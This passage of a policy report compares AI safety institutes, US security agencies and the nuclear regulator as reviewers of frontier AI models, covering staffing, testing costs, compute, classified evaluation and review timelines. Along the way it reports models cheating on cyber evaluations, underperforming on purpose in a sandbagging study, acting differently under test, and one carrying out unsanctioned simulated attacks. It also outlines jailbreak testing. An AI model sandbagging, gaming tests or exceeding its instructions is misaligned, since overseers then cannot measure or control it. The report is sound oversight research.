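Many of the most experienced people at both institutes used to work for developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer profiled the centre in July, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and UK AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

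Experience at an AI company is especially valuable because UK AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their leading models. Former employees may have to keep their old company's information confidential, but they still know which records a training run produces and which checks a team might skip before a launch. They can ask for documents that outsiders would not know about, and can tell when an answer is evasive.

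Reviewers may also own shares in a company whose model they review, or hope to work there next. The tour of duty makes the hope of a job a bigger problem, since a researcher on a two-year appointment may soon be applying to the same companies. Officials also take their knowledge to AI companies. Jasmine Wang, for instance, went from UK AISI to OpenAI's safety cases programme. Her move probably improved OpenAI's safety cases, but a former official can also teach a company which arguments reviewers find persuasive.

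Owning shares is the easier conflict of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI, a decision he called "expensive". NIST requires recruits to the Frontier Assessment team to disclose their financial interests confidentially within 30 days of starting and every year after.

A disclosure form doesn't show what job a reviewer hopes to get next. A regulator could bar departing reviewers from working for the companies they reviewed for a period such as a year. It would probably have to pay them during that time, or the rule would deter the people the regulator most needs. It could also bar new recruits from reviewing their former employer's models. Because there are about five leading laboratories, recruits could still do most of the work, but a small agency might have no biologist free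 to review one of the companies.

Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be a mistake. A rule like that would have kept out Christiano, Leung and Burns, and left the agency more dependent on the companies' own explanations.

Reviewers can also face pressure to go easy on a developer even if they never worked there. The UK AI Security Institute tells applicants to its red team that they may collaborate with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it relies on both companies' goodwill for access to their models. There is no clear sign that this has silenced the institute. On 28 September 2026, it published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

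### Evidence of technical depth

UK AISI's staff can find faults that developers have missed. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, according to The New York Times. In one demonstration, they used their own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave instructions for making anthrax. They took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. They published their findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

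Developers have acted on some of this work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, are better evidence. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

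The comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, because a system card might leave out anything the centre found in classified tests. Transformer reports that CAISSI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, but outsiders have little recent work to judge them by. In November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

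The system cards are also evidence of only one skill, breaking safeguards. Breaking a safeguard disproves the claim that it works, but a reviewer who fails to break it still has to decide whether the developer's argument is strong enough. There is much less public evidence that staff at either institute can judge such an argument, because neither appears to have published a review of a developer's whole risk argument comparable to METR's reviews of Anthropic.

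## Running independent tests: computing power, and whether regulators must train models

UK AISI's success in breaking safeguards is evidence that it is good at one kind of test, but a merits reviewer may have to run several others. Most of these tests cost little by the standards of AI development. Training a frontier model costs far more, and it is an open question whether a regulator must train its own models to assess developers' models.

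### What a regulator would run for itself

A regulator's most basic job in independent testing is to repeat the developer's capability tests, preferably with exercises the developer has never seen. In July 2026, NIST, the agency that houses CAISSI, unveiled a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

A test's result depends heavily on how long the tester lets the model work. Testers usually set a limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. This increased the length of the tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by the time a skilled person would need. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert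 about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. A regulator that sets a low token limit could therefore accept a false inability argument.

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that ordinary testing misses. The reviewer trains the model briefly on correct solutions to some exercises, then tests it on different ones. If its score rises sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already, because such brief training is very unlikely to have taught it.

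Staff and automated programs attack the safeguards by trying many ways to get the model to answer a forbidden request, and they record how much effort each success took. They have to repeat the attacks whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

Reading a model's activations usually involves a probe, a small statistical model that learns to recognise a pattern in them. The reviewer records the activations while the model gives answers known to be honest or dishonest, trains the probe to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones, and then applies it to new answers. The probe may have learned something irrelevant, such as the topic of the questions, so the reviewer also has to test it.

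When one of these tests finds nothing, either the model is fine or the test is poor. To find out which, a regulator can train a small model with a known flaw and see whether the test detects it. Airport managers check their security staff similarly, by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

Someone also has to read the test transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study of 6,390 transcripts in which researchers found refusals and faulty tools that can make a capable model look incapable. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

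### What a year of tests would cost

UK AISI's cyber test runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Irregular, an AI security company that ran a parallel study with its own tasks, paid under $1 for the easier runs and close to $100 for some of the hardest.

Suppose a regulator uses 78 exercises, the number in one of UK AISI's analyses, and gives the model ten attempts at each. It tests four versions of every model: the product as sold, a copy without safeguards, a fine-tuned copy and a copy with better tools. If the five leading laboratories each release four models or major updates a year, the sum is:

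- 78 exercises × 10 attempts × 4 versions × 20 models = 62,400 runs
- 62,400 runs × $10 = $624,000 a year

At $60 a run, the cyber tests would cost about $3.7 million. UK AISI's budget is roughly $90 million a year, so the tests would take between 1% and 4% of it.

Longer tasks could cost much more. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for work that would take a person a week. At $10 to $60 per 50 million tokens, a run of one billion tokens would cost $200 to $1,200. Adding 20 such tasks to the programme would mean another 16,000 runs, at $3 million to $19 million a year. Each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by about the same amount, so the last few successes are the most expensive. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of long runs from shorter ones.

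These estimates cover only the computing costs of cyber tests, at the prices of models released up to November 2025. Biology tests that use human volunteers or a laboratory would cost far more per result.

Even so, a regulator would probably run out of staff time before it ran out of money for computing. Spending an hour on each of the 62,400 transcripts would take more than 35 people working full-time for a year, about as many as work in the EU AI Office's whole safety unit. Two people could read a 5% sample in the same time.

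### The machines open to public bodies

When a regulator tests a closed model, most of the computing happens on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The regulator needs its own machines to fine-tune models with public weights, study their activations and train small models.

UK AISI is well placed for this. It has worked on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The machine ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, form the core of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power for researchers and companies. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised UK AISI guaranteed access to this pool and the freedom to decide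 how to use its allocation. The government also plans to expand the pool twentyfold by 2030.

Other users want the same machines. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports requests from start-ups for more than 67 million chip-hours within three months. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran continuously.

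Private companies have offered help too. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and the recipients Nvidia named are academic groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised a planned public biosecurity laboratory £200 million of credits for use on their own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits on that scale would pay for many tests, but a regulator should not depend on them, because the companies it reviews could stop giving them after an unwelcome finding.

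CAISI does not appear to publish how much computing power it has. The US Energy Department's laboratories own much larger machines than Britain's. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,500 accelerator chips, and Aurora, at Argonne, has about 63,700. That is roughly 8 and 12 times as many as Isambard-AI, although the chips come from different makers and are not directly comparable. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and Aurora serves scientists in many fields, so CAISI could expect to use only a small part of either.

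The largest developers have far more computing power. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of that year. A million chips is about 180 times as many as Isambard-AI has, though this was OpenAI's own forecast and many of those chips serve customers.

### Whether a regulator should train models

By a common rule of thumb, the number of computing operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens. The table applies this rule to two jobs and compares them with California's threshold for a frontier model. It assumes that each Isambard-AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed for the arithmetic common in training.

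| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | Less than 0.001% |
| Train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²² | 29,000 | 0.06% |
| Train a model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 145% |

A public body could fine-tune models every day and train several small ones a year. Training a single model at California's compute threshold would occupy all of Britain's most powerful public supercomputer for about a year and a half. A million similar chips could train it in about three days.

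The best argument for regulators training models is that their staff would learn things they are unlikely to pick up from documents. A regulator can hire people who have trained models at the developers, but their experience goes out of date.

Training models also lets a regulator check a developer's claims about training. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help make a biological weapon because it removed dangerous biology from the training data. A reviewer could train two small models, one with that material and one without, and then try to restore the missing knowledge to the second by fine-tuning it. If a few hours of fine-tuning restores the knowledge, the developer has to explain why its larger model would be different.

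The objections to regulators training their own models are strongest at the frontier. Training a frontier model would be expensive, and the result would reveal little about a company's model because the data and methods would differ. It would also create another set of weights that someone could steal, and any improvement the agency discovered could add to the race for capability.

Training models could also confuse the agency's role. Staff who had built a frontier model would have their own methods to defend, and might mistrust a company that used different ones. Congress acted on a similar concern in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because critics thought its jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted. It gave the regulatory work to the new NRC.

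These objections barely apply to small models, which are cheap, which nobody would want to steal, and which add little to what companies can already do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects much of the most advanced evaluation work to stay inside the leading companies, but still wants governments to be able to test each link between a model's capability and the harm it might cause, and to forecast how the technology could change. Experiments with small models would help with both.

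Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let a regulator practise on something closer to the frontier. Its staff can fine-tune them, remove their safeguards and examine their activations without asking a developer's permission. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The remaining gap matters because a method that works on an open model may fail on a newer one that is better at recognising tests.

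Testing a method on deliberately flawed models can show how far to trust it. In an experiment that UK AISI published in December 2025, one team fine-tuned five models, making some of them underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This is a serious problem for a claim that a model does not deceive its testers. It hardly matters for an inability argument, because a model that can do the task after one demonstration is dangerous whether or not it was hiding the skill.

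UK AISI has also investigated how training might cause a flaw in a model. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* lists a project with Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, on whether science fiction can make AI misaligned with human interests. One way to test this is to train otherwise identical models with and without such stories, which a public body could readily do.

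### How the nuclear regulator checks a calculation

The NRC does not design reactors, but it maintains its own computer programs, known as codes, for simulating them. Its staff can use these codes to recalculate results that a company has submitted, a process called confirmatory analysis.

Suppose a company wants approval for fuel rods whose metal tubes, called cladding, have a new chromium coating. It calculates that if a cooling pipe broke, the cladding would stay below the legal limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The reviewer first examines the company's method. Under the NRC's review plan, the company must estimate the uncertainty in its result or show that the result errs on the side of caution.

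A reviewer who wants more assurance can simulate the accident with the codes described in the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*. SCALE calculates how much heat the fuel still produces after the reactor shuts down, and PARCS calculates the power in each part of the core. FAST calculates the temperature, pressure and deformation of the fuel rods. TRACE combines these results with the flow of water and heat to calculate the temperature of the cladding during the accident. If the accident would badly damage the core, MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material would escape. The NRC says another code, MACCS, estimates where that material would travel and how it would affect people's health and the economy.

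The reviewer then varies the uncertain inputs, such as how the coating behaves at high temperature, and questions the company about the ones that change the answer most.

Confirmatory analysis is optional, and it is most useful when there is little evidence. Computer codes for new fuels are based on less data than codes for existing ones, so their results are less certain. The NRC therefore considers its own calculations critical to confidence in those reviews. It also starts preparing early, and a draft plan (NRC, 2019) set out the work needed to have codes ready for reactors unlike today's, in case the agency later had to check one.

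The codes are trusted because they have been tested against experiments. Some NRC reports compare earlier codes with accidents that engineers staged in test facilities, such as small leaks in an experimental reactor called LOFT. Others use real events, including valves that closed by accident at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden.

The analysis is not fully independent because the NRC gets some of its data on new materials from the companies that make the fuel. An error in that data could affect both sides' calculations.

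### Where the likeness to AI fails

The NRC can simulate an unbuilt reactor because the laws governing heat, water and neutrons are the same for every reactor. AI has no accepted theory of this kind. The nearest equivalent is scaling laws, which predict a model's average error on text from the amount of data and computing used to train it. Caputo notes that this error tracks practical abilities reasonably well but not exactly, and that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. A regulator therefore has to run a model to find out whether it could help with a cyberattack, because it can't calculate this from a design document.

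For the same reason, a small model cannot stand in for a large one as reliably as LOFT stood in for a power station. Engineers knew from physics which effects would change with size, but an AI researcher who finds that a safeguard works on a model with 7 billion parameters has to test it again on a model a hundred times larger.

Unlike fuel rods, some AI models also now behave differently when they are being tested. The NRC has used its family of codes for decades, while a set of hacking exercises may be useless within a year because new models solve all of them or were trained on the answers.

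A regulator can check its AI tests on deliberately flawed models, just as the reactor codes were checked against staged accidents, and it can build those models long before a safety case arrives. But no theory connects those results to a new frontier model, so the decisive tests still have to be run on that model. For that, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

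## Classified evaluation by security agencies and national laboratories

Some decisive tests depend on knowledge that governments keep secret. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, so a developer cannot simply hire physicists to write a realistic test. OpenAI acknowledged in system cards from early 2025 that it had no access to classified information for its nuclear tests and so could not assess some of the steps in building a weapon.

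### Why some tests are secret

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon focuses on the steps where builders usually fail. Anyone who obtained the questions would learn which steps those are, and the answer key would explain how to get past them. A cyber test can be just as sensitive if it includes software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

The knowledge behind a test may also need protecting. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a hostile state is trying an unusual way of attacking power stations, and build a test around that method. If the test became public, the state would know that its activity had been detected.

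Results are sensitive for a shorter time. A report that a model can carry out a particular attack helps criminals choose which model to use, but it matters less once the developer has improved the safeguards. Security researchers similarly report ordinary software flaws privately and publish them after the repair.

Test designers also hide questions because models do too well on tests they saw in training. They can do this and still publish the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI and released in October 2026. Scale withheld the test data but reported the scores of roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%.

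### Nuclear tests at the national laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the laboratories that design them. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The questions and detailed results remain secret.

In August 2025, Anthropic described one product of the work, a filter that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Government experts wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic built the filter from it. On a few hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms.

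The list of warning signs is a useful precedent because it turned classified knowledge into a standard that people without access to that knowledge could apply. However, the published figures cover only the filter and don't show how much help the model could give someone who got past it.

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this kind of work. The institute chaired the taskforce, and the other members came from the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), Energy (including ten of its laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and assess models together in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military uses.

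On paper, TRAINS had a civilian chair and most of the specialists needed for a merits review of catastrophic risks. But it doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any model, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the arrangement worked.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies the leading role. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS, though the agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

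The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the phrase could refer only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include deciding which models have crossed the threshold. That is probably right, since the order doesn't assign that decision to anyone else.

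The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, although news reports often say they come before the public release.

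The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. It also contains no request for developers to argue that their models are safe, so a company could take part without writing a safety case. The NSA could measure a model's hacking ability without considering whether its safeguards are adequate.

Participants may still face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and earlier tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract attackers. It notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking would need.

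### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

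The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely basis was a law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Lawfare explains that these notices, called "is-informed" letters, take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department has regularly used them to control sales of chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that giving someone access to a model counts as an export under the rules.

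It is also unclear who evaluated the models. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told Congress the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISSI's job. If CAISSI did assess the risk, outsiders cannot tell whether its evidence justified barring every foreign user.

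Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Lutnick explained the decision by saying that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He did not publish any test that the new safeguards had to pass.

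The decision may have been right. If officials had found a serious weakness in a model that could carry out cyberattacks, waiting for a public consultation would have been reckless. Even the Center for American Progress' highly critical *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, other developers could not learn from the episode what their safeguards would have to withstand.

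Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name. That description is persuasive for those weeks, because OpenAI had just seen its rival's products go offline. But a normal licensing system gives applicants a written standard and reasons for each decision, and neither company is known to have received these.

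### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a meeting the next day accepted it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The executive order does not classify the framework, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) made clear that the administration did not feel obliged to publish unclassified material.

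The table compares the order's text with what unnamed people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) about the framework.

| Subject | Text of the order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
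| Reviewers | NSA director makes the determination, consulting others | Various administration officials rather than a single office |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Version | "Model(s) under development" can be submitted for a decision on coverage | Companies encouraged to share versions close to public release |

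If these reports are accurate, the framework has two weaknesses as a safety measure. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a model capable of serious cyberattacks might escape review because a rival's model is better. The framework also excludes open models, though they are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Nobody can recall an open model after release, which is a good reason to test it beforehand.

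OpenAI's Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Astra appears to be the only model whose developer has publicly confirmed a review under the finished framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. UK AISI published its own finding about Astra's simulated attacks later that month, but no comparable result from the American review is public.

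Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, asked a court on 1 September to make several agencies speed up their processing of its requests for records about the framework. The White House does not appear to have published the framework's text since then.

### CAISSI and the White House

The secrecy also extended to CAISI, which, as a civilian body, had been able to share its findings with other researchers. Hindustan Times reported that about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The White House had already made it withdraw its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

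CAISSI's staff continued to evaluate models internally. Pausing publication might have made sense while agencies decided which results to classify, but the centre had still not resumed publishing by 8 November, three months after the framework was complete.

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit badly configured systems. This guidance could help a reviewer decide what to ask about a developer's containment measures, but it does not assess any company's model.

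In October the administration planned to move three CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director. A White House official blamed the need for the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised. By November CAISSI officials were reporting to a White House office, but only informally, according to Associated Press. Closer contact could help an urgent warning reach someone with the authority to act, but an informal arrangement is a poor way to provide it because there may be no record of who asked for a finding to be changed.

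Trump had meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Clayton's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. The Force has no publicly known power to approve a model. The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November, but that one deals with foreign interference, organised crime and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

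### What security agencies can and cannot check

The best argument for classified review is that it can resolve doubts nobody else can. One defeater for the cyber template was that a hostile state might train a model on its own collection of secret software flaws. The NSA can test this by training a model on secret flaws it knows about, while civilian testers can only guess at the effect. The NSA also has secure buildings in which to keep a model and specialists in breaking into foreign networks.

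Other agencies in the process are weaker. CISA is still short-staffed after recent losses, and the Brennan Center warns that a political purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could hamper the agency's part of the work.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Treasury and CISA help design the process, so the NSA does not fully control it, but they are also part of the government and bound by its secrecy rules. Tech Policy Press questions whether an intelligence agency should judge models by a standard the public cannot see.

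The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that values a model's hacking ability might be slow to recommend restricting the model, or might prefer to restrict everyone else's access.

Much of the process could be public without revealing any test questions. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, as well as yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

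A safety case reviewer would also need to know which version of the model the agency tested, which claim it tested, and whether the claim held. If a developer cited a classified result in its Model Report without those details, the EU AI Office would have to rely on the developer's account of the result.

Even a flawless cyber benchmark would cover only part of a safety case, because it would not measure biological weapons risk or a developer's ability to keep control of its own agents. Measuring hacking ability more precisely also cannot show that a developer's safeguards will hold, which is what the leading developers now have to argue.

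### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

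These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federation admits that another reviewer would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

The proposal would make assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors all four candidates, and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so it would be an awkward choice to check the agency's work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are also federally funded research centres, but the Energy Department sponsors them. Either could give a second opinion that is more independent of the NSA, provided it had enough cyber specialists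 and permission to disagree in writing.

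## How long a review takes: AI models, reactors and aircraft

Outside reviews of AI models take days or weeks, while NRC reviews of reactor designs and FAA reviews of aircraft take years. The figures are hard to compare because each type of review is timed from a different starting point to a different end point.

| Review | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces the model | Institute publishes its findings | 6 days |
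| METR, Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 3 weeks |
| METR, Anthropic's report on automated research | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 7½ weeks |
| US voluntary framework | Government gets access | Developer releases the model to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| NRC, first NuScale design | NRC accepts the application | Final safety evaluation | 41 months |
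| The same design, whole process | Application | Certification takes legal effect | 74 months |
| NRC, second NuScale design | Application | Review complete | 29 months |
| NRC, TerraPower construction permit | NRC accepts the application | Final safety evaluation | 19 months (target) |
| NRC, limit ordered in 2025 | Application | Final decision | 18 months at most |
| FAA, typical new aircraft type | Application | Type certificate | 5 to 9 years |
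| FAA, Boeing 787 | Application, March 2003 | Type certificate, August 2011 | 8 years 5 months |

The six days that The New York Times reported for Mythos measure how quickly UK AISI published, and its testers may have had the model for longer. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart appears to routinely publish the start and end dates of its tests. The American centre averaged roughly two evaluations a month up to May 2026, but several may have overlapped, so that rate is a poor guide to how long each test took.

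METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to a merits review. The shorter of the two would have fit within the 30-day US window, but the longer would not. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ninety days would have been enough time to complete either review and for the developer to fix what the reviewers found.

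### The NuScale review

NuScale Power consulted the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for eight years before applying for approval of its small reactor. NRC staff spent 43,000 hours on that early advice, according to a passage quoted in Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*. That is about 25 people working for a year.

NuScale's application for its small modular reactor design, dated 31 December 2016, was 12,000 pages long. The company later supplied more than 2 million further pages for audits, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. The NRC's 42-month review schedule began only when it accepted the application on 23 March 2017.

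Reviewers began with a preliminary evaluation and many written questions. They then listed the open issues, resolved them with the company, and took the evaluation twice to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel independent of the NRC's staff. They finished on 28 August 2020, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*.

The NRC met its schedule, but the schedule covered only part of the process. The certification took legal effect in February 2023, according to IEER (2023), a research group critical of the design. The NRC also counted the second phase as complete in July 2019, although two chapters of the evaluation were still preliminary.

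Much of the delay during the review came from NuScale's unfinished design. NRC staff recall in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that NuScale applied before it had completed the piping design or tested a new valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests led to design changes, which required more audits and confirmatory analysis. NuScale filed five revisions during the review, according to the ACRS. The NRC proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 and met that target about 70% of the time.

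The total hours and fees for NuScale are harder to find. The company announced that the first phase alone took 115,000 hours. Industry slides from April 2018 on the NRC's website list a bill of $29 million after 14 months and an expected total of $55 million to $65 million, plus $12 million for the earlier advice. Together, the hours and the bill imply a rate of about $250 an hour, so the forecast total would correspond to 220,000 to 260,000 hours. That is roughly 40 people working full-time for the whole 41 months, about as many as work in the EU AI Office's safety unit.

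The estimate is plausible for a new design. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports that six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours, averaging 179,395. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, a review of average length would cost about $57 million.

### Faster reactor reviews, and aircraft

The NRC reviewed NuScale's second design in about a third less time than the first. NuScale completed its application on 1 January 2023, and the NRC finished in May 2025, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. The power of each reactor module had increased from 50 to 77 megawatts, but the reviewers already knew much of the design.

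The NRC has also shortened its schedules by running some reviews in parallel. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, reports that legal, management and ACRS reviews have at times taken about a third of the schedule. For a TerraPower plant in Wyoming, the NRC decided to run the management, environmental and ACRS reviews at the same time, which helped cut the planned time from 27 months to 19. For a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, it planned just under 17 months, helped by an existing site permit and the Canadian regulator's earlier analysis. These were still targets in October 2025 and excluded the final decision by the NRC's commissioners.

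Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, prompted the TerraPower change. It required the NRC to set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The order also called for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover, so a late review would cost the agency money. A missed deadline would not give the applicant permission to build.

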